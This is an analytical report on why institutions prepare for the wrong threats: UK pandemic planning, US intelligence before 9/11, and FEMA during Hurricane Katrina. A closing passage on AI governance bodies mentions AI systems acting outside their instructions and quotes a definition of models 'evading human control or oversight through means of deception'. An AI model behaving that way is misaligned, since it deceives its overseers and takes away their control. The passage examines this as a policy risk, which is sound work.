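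The evidence suggests that accepting that a pandemic would spread did more harm than choosing to plan for influenza, because it removed the reason to prepare for containment. The evidence does not support assigning a percentage to each cause. Weak capacity and poor follow-up would have made a severe influenza pandemic disastrous too. But two of the inquiry's expert witnesses said that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully prepared for a previously unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed.

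### Planning since the pandemic

The national risk assessment of 2022 included more general pandemic scenarios. In March 2026 the government replaced the 2011 strategy with a *Pandemic preparedness strategy* for all four nations, which aims to improve capabilities step by step until 2030. The UK government (2026) says its approach in England is "not just preparing for the pandemic we just had". The new strategy is closer to all-hazards planning because it puts more weight on capacities useful against several diseases. The government has also announced about £1 billion for health protection. It promises to replenish and diversify stocks of protective equipment, according to National Health Executive's *UK overhauls pandemic preparedness with new strategy*.

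The largest test so far is Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of participants from all four nations. Its three main days, in September and October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a fictional enterovirus. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The designers corrected two faults of Cygnus by choosing a disease other than influenza and starting early enough to practise containment. Preparations for Pegasus also exposed some familiar problems, including inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to feedback from 17 local emergency-planning groups that took part in an earlier tabletop exercise, Solaris (The MJ, *Pandemic pandemonium*).

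Whether officials act on the findings from Pegasus will matter more than the choice of virus. Hallett recommended publishing findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The government promised the full Pegasus report for winter 2026, more than a year after the third exercise day. Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* says ministers planned a recovery phase for summer 2026, and the wait is shorter if counted from then. Some early findings went into the new strategy.

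The Faculty of Public Health (FPH, 2026), the professional body for public health, welcomed the strategy but wants clearer governance and a sustained workforce. Ministers have promised a pandemic action plan for adult social care by 2027, 11 years after participants in Cygnus questioned whether the sector could cope (The Care Home Environment, *Ministers promise adult social care pandemic action plan by 2027*).

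## Why US intelligence agencies adapted slowly to al-Qaeda

Unlike British planners, who had no scenario for anything like Covid-19, American intelligence chiefs were warning about the threat they faced, al-Qaeda, years before 11 September 2001. Yet their agencies went on working much as they had against the Soviet Union. In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that officials recognised both the danger and the need to reorganise but could not make the changes. She extended the argument in *Spying Blind* (2007), drawing on public documents and interviews with 75 current and former officials.

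### What the agencies knew and what they changed

The director of central intelligence ran the CIA and was nominally responsible for the other intelligence agencies. From 1994 the director gave Congress an annual public assessment of threats, which always listed terrorism as a significant danger. By 1998 terrorism was in the top tier, and in February 2001 the director, George Tenet, called it the greatest threat to national security. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, Tenet declared in a memo that the agencies were at war with Osama bin Laden, the group's leader, and that he wanted no resources or people spared.

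The agencies did change their priorities. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, says the share of intelligence resources devoted to Soviet matters fell from 58% in 1980 to 13% by 1993. Direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled during the 1990s, even though overall budgets were tight. In 1996 the government set up a unit to track bin Laden.

Zegart counts an organisation as having adapted only if it makes large changes that improve its fit with its surroundings. An agency can therefore launch many initiatives and still fall behind a threat that grows faster. On 11 September 2001, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had five analysts assigned to bin Laden. The FBI had formally made terrorism its top priority in 1998, but only 6% of its staff worked on it, and new agents got more time for holidays than for counterterrorism training.

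### Counting the recommendations

To avoid hindsight, Zegart judged the agencies against recommendations made before the attacks of 11 September 2001. She collected 12 unclassified studies from the preceding decade: six by bipartisan commissions, three by think tanks and three by government bodies, including the FBI's strategic plan. Of their 514 recommendations, 340 concerned intelligence, and she traced what had become of each of these by the day of the attacks.

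| What happened to the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officials carried it out | 35 | 10% |
| Officials carried out part of it | 30 | 9% |
| Officials acted, to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| Nobody acted | 268 | 79% |

Even the 35 proposals counted as successes include some minor ones to keep studying a problem. Of the 340 proposals, 106 concerned staff skills and information sharing, 94 coordination between agencies, 56 setting priorities and 31 the use of spies. After the attacks, the 9/11 Commission and a joint congressional inquiry faulted the agencies on the same four points, which Zegart takes as evidence that the earlier studies were right.

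Zegart's count is good evidence that the weaknesses were well known and that little happened, but it is a poor measure of how badly the agencies did. Governments ignore many recommendations on many subjects, so the 79% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share they usually ignore. The total also counts repeated proposals separately, so one that six studies made counts six times. Of the 340 recommendations, 59 come from studies that began reporting in 1999 or later, which left less than three years to act on them. No government could have carried out all 340, since nine studies recommended more aggressive use of human spies and one recommended less.

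Zegart concedes that politicians sometimes create commissions to deflect blame and that some of the proposals look short-sighted now. She counts every proposal because picking out the good ones would mean relying on hindsight. That choice is reasonable, but it gives trivial and vital proposals the same weight.

### The case of Khalid al-Mihdhar

Zegart follows particular cases to connect the ignored recommendations to the attacks, because a table of them can't show that link. The best-documented case is that of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers.

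1. In January 2000 CIA officers watched a secret al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. They obtained al-Mihdhar's photograph, full name and passport number, and learned that he had a visa for repeated visits to the United States. They did not put him on the State Department's watchlist, which would have barred him from entering, and did not tell the FBI about the visa.
2. Al-Mihdhar flew to Bangkok with two other men, Nawaf al-Hazmi and one known as Khallad. The flight took two hours, less time than the CIA's urgent messages, and the officers lost all three. The agency divided its work by territory, and no office was responsible for finding them again.
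3. In March the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had entered the United States. It still did not put either man on the watchlist.
4. In January 2001 the CIA learned that Khallad was a key figure in the bombing of the USS *Cole*, which had killed 17 American sailors. Al-Mihdhar was temporarily outside the United States, so a watchlist entry might have kept him from returning.
5. In June a CIA analyst showed al-Mihdhar's photograph to FBI agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. One of them asked why the CIA had been following him. The analyst gave them his name and nothing else.
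6. On 23 August the CIA finally had both men put on the watchlist and alerted the FBI. The FBI classed the search as "routine", its lowest priority, and gave it to one of its 56 field offices, where it went to an agent who had just finished his first year, according to Zegart (2023), in *I Spy a Problem*.

Nineteen days later, al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi helped crash American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. That night the FBI found al-Mihdhar's correct address in just a few hours, using his name and open sources.

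Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to the information about the two men. They had no training in watchlisting and no clear procedure for it, because keeping foreign terrorists out of the country had mattered little during the Cold War. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to put such people on the watchlist.

The CIA had singled out al-Mihdhar and briefed senior officials on the Malaysian meeting before it lost track of him. Zegart uses this to rebut a common defence of the agencies, that the important warning was buried among thousands of false ones, as Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962 about Pearl Harbor. Nor does a lack of money explain why the CIA did not add his name to the watchlist, since doing so costs almost nothing. The CIA failed by the standard of what a better-directed agency could have done with the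 same resources.

The effect of a watchlist entry is less certain, because al-Qaeda might have sent someone else in al-Mihdhar's place. Following al-Hazmi would probably have achieved more. Investigators believe he was second-in-command of the operation, and he met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams that summer. Both men had lived in San Diego under their own names and had many contacts with an FBI informant. The agent who handled the informant testified that the CIA's information "would have made a huge difference", though he was speaking after the attacks.

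Zegart counts 23 opportunities to stop the September 11 plot, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI, and argues that missing every one points to something fundamentally broken. This part of her argument is weak because the list, like any sample of disasters, has selection bias. Nobody would have compiled it if officials had used one of those opportunities to stop the plot. Several of the 23 also share one cause, the lack of a watchlisting habit, so they are not independent evidence. The al-Mihdhar case is convincing because of its details, and it would be just as convincing if the FBI had stopped another plot.

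### Three causes of slow change

Many accounts of the attacks blame individuals. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, contrasted the summer of 2001 with December 1999, when the national security adviser held daily meetings about threats to the millennium celebrations. He believed that similar meetings in 2001 would have uncovered the news of the two men. In Zegart's account, a customs inspector, Diana Dean, stopped the millennium plot against Los Angeles airport when she noticed a fidgety driver coming off a ferry from Canada and found that he was carrying explosives. Her agency was not on heightened alert, and she credited her training and experience. This is evidence against the idea that the meetings saved the airport, though one arrest cannot show that leaders make no difference, and Zegart does not claim that it does.

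Her own explanation has three parts, the first of which is the nature of organisations. Officials decide with limited time and information, staff grow attached to familiar routines, and dividing work among specialist units keeps each unit from seeing what the others know. In the summer of 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that bin Laden might be sending men to American flight schools, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, and the New York office began looking for al-Mihdhar. None of the three offices knew what the others were doing.

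The second cause is self-interest. Presidents and members of Congress gain few votes by changing how the CIA manages its staff. Agencies want to keep control of their own people and budgets. In the late 1990s Tenet ordered that officials serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks, and every agency, including his own, ignored him. Managers did not want to lend out their best people, and those people feared that leaving would slow their careers. Each of them acted sensibly, but their choices kept the agencies apart.

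The third cause is that American government is fragmented, which gives opponents of a reform many places to block it. The director of central intelligence controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget, and the secretary of defence controlled the rest. Changing that required a law passed by both houses of Congress. In 1947, rival agencies had used the same opportunities to keep strong central powers out of the law that created the CIA. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces the idea of a central intelligence chief back to 1955 and lists proposals from 1976, 1985 and 2002 that failed because of bureaucratic and political resistance.

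These causes explain slow reform in general better than they explain the slow response to al-Qaeda. They existed throughout the Cold War and still exist, so they cannot by themselves explain why agencies sometimes changed quickly.

### Inertia and the competency trap

For her first cause, Zegart draws on sociologists who mostly studied businesses. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that rigidity is partly a by-product of success. Customers, courts and governments favour organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for how they did it. To do this, an organisation has to keep the same structure from day to day, which also makes the structure hard to change. They called this structural inertia, and considered an organisation inert if it reorganises more slowly than its surroundings change.

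J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI for 47 years, gave every field office the same forms and procedures and judged each office by its arrests and convictions. This made the bureau dependable at preparing criminal cases, which agents worked on one at a time and kept confidential until trial. A search for two men who had not yet committed a crime did not fit this system. Assigning it to a junior agent was normal, because agents advanced by getting convictions and this search was unlikely to produce one.

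Inertia in businesses matters less to the economy as a whole because new firms replace the ones that cannot change. Government has much less of this turnover, so no better competitor replaces an intelligence agency that falls behind. Herbert Kaufman found that 85% of a sample of federal agencies from 1923 still existed 50 years later.

Barbara Levitt and James March described a related problem, the competency trap, in 1988. An organisation that gets good results from an inferior method keeps using that method and becomes more skilled at it. As a result, the organisation never gains enough experience with a better method to benefit from it. The invented example below compares a familiar way of collecting intelligence with a new one that improves with practice.

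| Useful results | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| New method | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Lead of the new method, running total | −20 | −30 | −30 | −20 | 0 | +30 |

The new method's annual output catches up in the third year, but its running total doesn't catch up until the end of the fifth. A manager who leaves after three years will have produced 210 results with the familiar method or 180 with the new one. A senior official told Zegart that intelligence managers stay in a job for only about three years. CIA directors stayed an average of two years in the decade after the attacks, according to *Implementing Change* (Zegart, 2011).

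In the 1990s, US intelligence agencies were used to working with satellites and electronic surveillance, which were well suited to counting Soviet warheads but much less useful for getting inside a terrorist group. Conservative estimates put spending on human spies in 1997 at $1.6 billion, a little more than the cost of building and launching one spy satellite. Old habits also held back human spying, because CIA officers had learned to recruit Soviet officials at cocktail parties. Robert Baer, a former officer, says that even after the embassy bombings of 1998 the agency had no case officer who spoke Pashto, the language of Afghanistan's largest ethnic group.

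### Was reorganisation the remedy?

In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006), an exchange in *International Security*, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long found Zegart's account of inertia compelling but rejected much of the argument she based on it. They objected that she assumed, without justification, that a new threat calls for a new organisation, and that she preferred centralisation whatever the international situation. They also denied that the September 11 attacks resulted from a failure to adapt, arguing that the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat and good tactical warning of the attacks. They called September 11 a national failure rather than an intelligence failure.

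If their first objection is right, the 268 ignored recommendations are weak evidence, since officials may have been wise to ignore them. Zegart's best answer, in *Spying Blind*, is that the inquiries after the attacks found the weaknesses that the studies had described. This supports the studies' account of the problems more than their proposed solutions, because two sets of experts can agree that agencies fail to cooperate and both be wrong that a new chief would make them cooperate. According to the Hoover Institution, Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued that the 9/11 Commission exaggerated the benefits of central control over intelligence and neglected the research on surprise attacks.

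Both sides are partly right about warning. Tenet and others had described the danger accurately for years, as Zegart herself documents. The claim that tactical warning was good is much harder to accept, because most of the reports in the summer of 2001 pointed to an attack overseas. The CIA's briefing for President George W. Bush on 6 August did concern attacks inside the United States, but it gave its recipients little they could act on. By Zegart's word count, 82% of it was about events between 1993 and 1999. The CIA left out al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's arrival, and reassured the president that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden, a number officials later admitted was inflated.

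An example by Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, which Zegart reproduces, shows why structure matters and why it is hard to prescribe. Nine analysts each report whether terrorist activity is rising among one type of group in one region. Each of the three bureau chiefs passes on a concern if at least two of his three analysts say yes. The director alerts the president if at least two of the bureaus are concerned.

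| Is activity rising? | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al-Qaeda | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groups linked to Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffiliated groups | Yes | No | No |

If each bureau covers a region, only the bureau for region A has the two yeses needed to raise a concern, so the director does not alert the president. If each bureau covers a type of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran bureaus both raise a concern and the director alerts him, even though the analysts' answers are the same. If the rows and columns were swapped, the president would be alerted under the regional structure instead. Reorganising an agency therefore changes which dangers it detects, and no structure can detect them all.

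The al-Mihdhar case also involved both procedural and structural failures. A written rule and a short training course might have put him on the watchlist in January 2000 without any reorganisation. The structural failures were that nobody was in charge of him once he crossed from one CIA territory into another, and that the FBI had no normal way of running a search from more than one office.

Events after the attacks give the critics some support. UT News' *Intelligence Reform After 10 Years* (2015) credits later successes against al-Qaeda largely to steps the agencies took on their own immediately after the attacks, and describes the implementation of the 2004 reform law as "fitful". If so, the agencies could change without a reorganisation once they were frightened enough. But this explains little about the years before an attack, when nobody is that frightened, and Zegart set out to explain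 those years.

### Rovner's case for doing less

Rovner (2021) later took the defence of specialisation further in *Think Small*, which responds to calls for intelligence agencies to take on climate change and pandemics. Doing so would mean hiring scientists, relying more on public data and working closely with universities and companies. He thinks the agencies should do less about such threats, because what they offer policymakers is secret information. Almost everything a government needs to know about the climate comes from scientists who publish their work. In the 1990s the CIA produced environmental analyses that merely repeated what the Environmental Protection Agency and academics had already done.

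Rovner would have spies answer only narrow questions about subjects such as climate change and epidemics, and leave the rest to others. An American diplomat preparing for climate talks with China could use a secret report on what Xi Jinping privately thinks of the American proposals, or on which of his advisers disagree. Governments may also hide where an epidemic began or how it has affected their armed forces. An agency that spreads itself more widely risks letting its craft decay and losing recruits who joined for access to secrets. Researchers and the World Health Organization have their own reasons to keep a distance from spies. The American Interest's *Intelligence as a Service Industry* (2012) makes a related case for keeping many separate agencies, because a single one would look tidier but would probably serve its varied customers no better.

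Rovner's argument is strong for threats that have no adversary and plenty of public data. Al-Qaeda, however, was a small group of people hiding their plans, which is the kind of target a government needs spies for. By Rovner's own standard, the agencies of the 1990s should have done more about it. His division of labour also works only if somebody competent does the rest of the work, policymakers listen to them, and someone keeps checking that the other threat is still rare or mild enough to favour a specialist over a generalist.

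### The turn to terrorism and its later cost

After 2001 the agencies did reorganise around terrorism. Governments created a director of national intelligence, a National Counterterrorism Center, the Department of Homeland Security and more than 70 regional, state and local centres for combining reports of terrorist threats. Zegart estimates that intelligence spending rose 49% in real terms between 2001 and 2022. CISAC's *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* calls the nearly two decades after the attacks arguably one of the most successful periods in the history of American intelligence, citing foiled plots and the hunt for bin Laden.

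Zegart's judgement of the effort has varied. In 2007 she wrote that the worst weaknesses remained. In 2011 she credited the reforms with some major successes but thought that others had failed or had only added bureaucracy. She pointed to the failed bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and of Times Square in 2010. By 2023 she thought that the extra spending had helped to defend the country "to great effect". This later view does not fit easily with her theory, since the three causes of slow change were still present. A large enough shock, followed by heavy spending, apparently overcame them for one threat.

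In the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, written 20 years after the September 11 attacks, Zegart argues that the agencies became skilled at fighting al-Qaeda just as it stopped being the main danger. China, Russia, cyberattacks and new technology had become more pressing, and the agencies were again struggling to keep up. In *I Spy a Problem*, she says that the money for counterterrorism ended up "hard-wiring the bureaucracy to fight the last war". She finds that the agencies adapted slowly both in the 1990s, when budgets fell by about 20%, and after 2001, when budgets grew, and she concludes that structure, culture and career incentives matter more than money. Two periods are limited evidence for that conclusion, and Zegart admits that outsiders can only speculate about how well the agencies spend their budgets, because the budgets are secret.

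Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election is the natural test of whether the agencies repeated their mistake of the 1990s, because it came after 15 years of restructuring around terrorism. Zegart names Russian election interference among the threats that now demand change. If the agencies recognised the 2016 campaign late because their best people were working on terrorism, they had made the same mistake again. *Spying Blind* traced what officials knew about al-Qaeda and when, but Zegart's essay does not do this for the Russian campaign. Any delay could also have been due to the novelty of the method. Her claim that the agencies are again organised around the previous threat is therefore plausible for Russia, but less well supported than her account of al-Qaeda.

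Preventing another attack on the scale of September 11 may have been worth giving less attention to other threats, so even a late response to Russia would not prove that the turn to terrorism was a mistake. The avoidable error would have been to keep dividing attention the same way after the danger had changed again.

Zegart and Rovner agree that secret agencies are poorly suited to using public information, but they disagree about who should do that work. Zegart wants a new, independent agency for open-source intelligence because the existing ones "will always favor secrets". Rovner would leave most of it to researchers outside government and let the agencies concentrate on stealing secrets.

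## Homeland Security, Hurricane Katrina and all-hazards planning

The attacks of 11 September 2001 also changed how the United States organises its response to disasters. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states prepare for emergencies and recover from them, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). When Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, DHS could not cope with a type of disaster the country knew well. Congressional inquiries found that the shift in focus to terrorism had contributed to the failure, along with many factors unrelated to it.

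### What FEMA lost after 2001

FEMA had a mixed record before the merger. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the National Academy of Public Administration called it "a patient in triage". FEMA then improved greatly under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)* (2006), a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's report on Katrina.

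In March 2001, before the September 11 attacks, a national security commission proposed building a homeland security agency around FEMA and its regional offices. The law that created DHS also covered both natural and man-made crises, and nobody had planned FEMA's merger into DHS as a way to make it a counterterrorism body.

President George W. Bush proposed that FEMA handle all preparation for terrorism. Congress instead gave much of this work to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which moved to DHS from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. The office's grants to states and some urban areas grew from about $91 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $2.7 billion in fiscal year 2003, according to a February 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

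In January 2004 the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to another office in his department. He and his aides believed that in an age of terrorism, preparedness needed a law enforcement component. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had warned him that the change would separate the people who respond to disasters from the state and local officials they work with. Without the grants, FEMA had little influence over how states planned and trained. Alabama's emergency management director later told senators that states saw FEMA's staff only when there was a disaster.

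FEMA also had to carry out a national emergency plan that others had written. The law required FEMA to combine the government's emergency plans into a single national one, but DHS gave the job first to the agency responsible for airport security, which hired a contractor, and then to the secretary's staff.

Meanwhile, FEMA's workforce was shrinking. About 500 of its roughly 2,500 permanent posts were vacant when Katrina struck. Its national emergency response teams, which set up the federal operation at a disaster, had shrunk from 125–175 members each to about 25. In June 2004 the officials who lead federal operations at disasters warned Brown that these teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". He did not reply, and later said he had been unable to get the money.

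Brown claimed that DHS had cut FEMA's core budget by 14.8%. According to the House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), senior officials vigorously disputed this and said that much of the money had moved with FEMA's former duties or paid for shared services. The inquiries did not settle the dispute, but the vacancies and the decline of the teams are much less in doubt.

### Twelve attacks and three natural disasters

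In *Homeland Security* (2005), GAO examined the 15 scenarios DHS used to work out what the country's emergency services should be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

Congress divided the money in a similar way. The three largest grant programmes for police, fire and other emergency services were all explicitly aimed at terrorism, and they received almost $2.4 billion in the 2005 financial year. Programmes for all hazards received about $960 million, or 29% of the total.

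Officials said they had chosen the scenarios for their consequences, not their probability, and to cover the full range of tasks that responders might face. They left out floods and other frequent disasters because they thought the country already had well-tested responses to them. On this view, devoting 12 of the 15 scenarios to terrorism did not imply that it made up 80% of the risk, and it made sense to spend new money on the least familiar dangers.

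The argument holds only if the existing capacity for natural disasters stays intact while the new capacity is built, but FEMA's capacity was shrinking. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, Dave Liebersbach, head of the association of state emergency managers, told a House subcommittee that the successful response to the hurricanes of 2004 had depended on earlier programmes. He expected the government to fail if a similar season came five years later.

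Local officials had noticed the imbalance too. GAO asked emergency departments whether DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, and 31 of the 39 that answered disagreed that they did. GAO had not drawn a random sample, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole country. Alabama held or joined about 50 exercises a year, and its officials said that federal rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism. This may have been less harmful than it sounds, because participants could practise an evacuation whatever the supposed cause.

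### The federal response in August 2005

Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August, when and where forecasters had predicted. FEMA had already moved supplies into the region, and Louisiana's officials had said they were satisfied with them. The supplies would have been adequate for an ordinary hurricane but were far from enough for Katrina. The national plan had an annex for catastrophes, but DHS believed it applied only to events with little or no notice. The Select Committee rejected this reading because the annex said only that a catastrophe might come without much warning.

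Levees and floodwalls gave way, and most of New Orleans flooded. FEMA sent a newly formed response team that had never trained together and lacked equipment. Its urban search and rescue teams had no means of rescuing people from water. FEMA considered only 27 of its 52 disaster medical teams fully operational.

On 31 August about 1,000 FEMA workers were on their way to New Orleans, but many turned back after reports and rumours of violence. In Mississippi the lead federal official, Bill Carwile, never had enough staff, so he filled FEMA positions with Forest Service employees and firefighters from distant cities. Even so, the House inquiry found that FEMA's response was in some respects larger than any before.

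### Which failures came from the focus on terrorism

Terry Ebbert, who ran homeland security for New Orleans, had asked to spend federal grant money on inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods, but officials refused. Suzanne Mencer, the former head of the grants office, said that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful in a terrorist attack, and that some local officials had read the rules too narrowly. Boats should have met that condition, since GAO listed sabotage of dams and dikes as the terrorist equivalent of a flood. Ebbert's account suggests that officials applied the grant rules more strictly than they needed to, much as Prevent's officers did with their statute.

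The other failures are harder to attribute.

| Failure during Katrina | Link to the terrorism focus | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA and the states had planned too little together | Strong, because DHS moved preparedness grants to an office focused on terrorism | Vacancies and the loss of experienced staff |
| Response teams were small and untrained | Uncertain, because an attack would have required the same teams | Refused funding requests |
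| DHS did not use the catastrophe annex | Possible, because attacks usually come without warning, but so do earthquakes | Misreading of the plan |
| FEMA was slow to arrange contracts | Little | A purchasing office of 36 people, when a DHS study said it needed at least 95 |
| FEMA's leaders lacked experience | None shown | Political appointments |
| New Orleans flooded | None | Levees designed decades earlier, and the storm itself |

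DHS's neglect of the response teams is the most revealing failure, because it left the country less prepared for terrorism as well as for storms. A large bomb or a chemical attack would also have needed people who could set up a command post and bring in supplies. DHS had put money into preventing attacks and equipping local services while neglecting the federal teams that would deal with the aftermath of an attack or a storm.

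The government as a whole could have afforded stronger teams if it had set better priorities. For the 2005 financial year, FEMA asked for $80 million to improve the teams and $20 million to plan housing after a catastrophe, but DHS refused. The $100 million was about 4% of what Congress gave the three big terrorism grant programmes that year. DHS could not simply have taken the money from those grants, because Congress had reserved them for states and cities.

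It is unclear how much difference the money would have made. Carwile thought trained teams would have helped, but the system had older weaknesses. Twelve studies since 1992 had found problems with the reservists who make up most of FEMA's workforce in a disaster. Several of FEMA's senior field officials said the agency could handle small and medium-sized disasters but had never been organised for very large ones. Some of the mistakes made after Hurricane Andrew, long before DHS existed, happened again in 2005.

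State and local governments also bore responsibility. The Jackson Free Press reported from the Senate inquiry that New Orleans had for years neglected to prepare for large emergencies. The mayor made evacuation mandatory only the day before landfall. The House inquiry criticised officials at every level, from the president down, for reacting to events instead of anticipating them, according to The New York Sun's *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation*.

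The Senate committee found no evidence that placing FEMA in DHS was a problem, though some blamed the merger. It reasoned that the larger department had more people and equipment to offer. It did call separating preparedness from response a mistake. That distinction is persuasive for the grants that moved in 2004. The next secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced in July 2005 that he would remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work, but the change took effect only in October, so it can't have weakened the response to Katrina.

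### What different emergencies have in common

All-hazards planning starts from what responders must do, whatever the cause of the emergency. One expert told GAO that managing the scene at the Pentagon on September 11 combined five familiar routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Many departments preferred equipment with several uses, partly because staff who use it every day stay familiar with it, and one official worried about specialist equipment "rotting on the shelf".

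DHS had listed 36 capabilities that the country needed, and GAO found that 30 of them applied to every kind of emergency. Those 30 included communications, evacuation, search and rescue, command at the scene, and medical surge, the ability to treat far more patients than usual.

The other six were specific to terrorism. Five concerned prevention: recognising threats, sharing information about them, analysing intelligence, investigating suspects, and detecting chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. The sixth was protecting important infrastructure from attack. These tasks require people who can identify those responsible and keep sources secret. Secrecy can hinder ordinary emergency work, where responders need to share information widely. DHS planners listed security classification as an obstacle to collecting information on how well prepared the country was.

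GAO's count of 30 shared capabilities does not mean that five-sixths of preparedness transfers from one danger to another. The capabilities differ greatly in size and cost, and a single capability can include very different tasks. Search and rescue was on the shared list, yet FEMA's teams could search a collapsed building but not a flooded street. Some of the terrorism-only work also transfers, such as installing shatterproof glass, which protects people from both bombs and storms.

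In a report published on 10 August 2005, less than three weeks before Hurricane Katrina, GAO judged that DHS's response plan, command system and draft preparedness goal all took an all-hazards approach. Even so, most of the grant money went to terrorism programmes, because laws and presidential orders gave terrorism special emphasis. An all-hazards plan identifies capacities that can serve several purposes, but officials still have to decide how much of each to buy and whether the specialists for one danger are crowding out the rest.

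DHS's list of scenarios was also of limited use without enough people and equipment to respond. The list included a major hurricane, whereas British planners had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic. FEMA had even started detailed planning for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans, known as Hurricane Pam, but budget cuts then kept its staff from some of the follow-up workshops.

### The reform of 2006

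The Senate committee wanted to abolish FEMA and create a new agency within DHS, which would report to the president during a crisis, as American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reported. Congress chose to keep FEMA and strengthen it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (2007) sets out the main changes in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, most of which took effect the following March:

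- FEMA got back most preparedness work, including grants, so the same agency would help states plan and respond.
- It became a distinct body within DHS, like the Coast Guard. The secretary could no longer substantially reduce its functions or move most of them elsewhere.
- Its head could make recommendations directly to Congress after informing the secretary.
- It had to build "common capabilities" for all hazards and "unique capabilities" for the events that posed the greatest risk.

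The last requirement improves on a simple all-hazards mandate, because shared capacities are not enough for every danger. The act also addressed specific problems from 2005, with a registry to reunite separated families and a system for tracking supplies. A separate law dealt with evacuating pets. These measures are useful in many disasters, but lawmakers were again responding to the most recent one.

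Later disasters are an imperfect test of the reform because storms differ in strength and location, and FEMA's budget and leaders have changed repeatedly. In 2017, Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria hit Texas, Florida and Puerto Rico within about a month, and the response in Puerto Rico drew heavy criticism. Returning preparedness to FEMA had not guaranteed that it could handle several large disasters at once.

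### FEMA in 2026

The most recent threat to FEMA's capacity was an attempt to abolish or drastically shrink it. David Richardson, who became its acting head in May 2025 with no disaster management experience, planned to cut its headquarters staff from about 6,000 to no more than 2,000 by that November. According to NPR's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026), the effort failed but worsened existing problems, including understaffing and delays in paying for recovery. Employees no longer expect abolition or mass layoffs, NPR reports. GAO has also raised concerns about whether the agency has enough staff.

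Congress had set requirements for FEMA's leaders and limited the secretary's power to dismantle the agency, but those protections could not ensure experienced leadership or a full workforce. FEMA had no permanent head in President Donald Trump's second term until August 2026, when Cameron Hamilton took the position (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*).

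The debate is now about which disasters FEMA should handle. A panel appointed by Trump has proposed an overhaul that would make aid harder for survivors to get and shift costs to state and local governments, according to an analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. Richardson's *Last Chance*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Newsweek, describes a leaked FEMA memo that calls for winding down routine disaster assistance within six months. Richardson supports the aim but doubts it will happen, because he thinks officials are afraid to cut staff and states have come to depend on federal money.

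If FEMA left routine floods to the states, it could concentrate on catastrophes, where it was weakest in 2005. But its staff would lose regular practice, and the states would need the money and people to take over. Unless the government paid for frequent large exercises and kept the response teams at full strength, the change could leave FEMA less prepared for the disasters it still had to handle.

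## How far AI governance bodies are built around misuse

In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security's planning scenarios included a hurricane, but most of its grant money went to preparing for terrorism. The dangers an institution lists are therefore a poor guide to what it can handle, and this also applies to the AI bodies that governments have created since 2023. Governments may have designed them with terrorists and hackers in mind and given little thought to an AI system that acts outside its instructions.

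A body can be unready for loss of control because its mandate omits the risk, it has no power to act on it, or the methods it would use are untested. Only the first is strictly a threat-model mismatch, since the other two can weaken a body just as badly against misuse.

### The American centre's changing mission

The US AI Safety Institute opened in early 2024 within NIST, the federal standards institute. The government's threat model then included loss of control. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order gave three examples of what would make a general-purpose model dangerous: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

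The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), is narrower and covers only deliberate misuse. One footnote quotes the order's definition in full, and another excludes accidental harms to public safety. The draft sets seven objectives, which include measuring the risk of misuse, protecting the model from unauthorised access and responding to misuse after release. Its appendices apply these objectives to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks.

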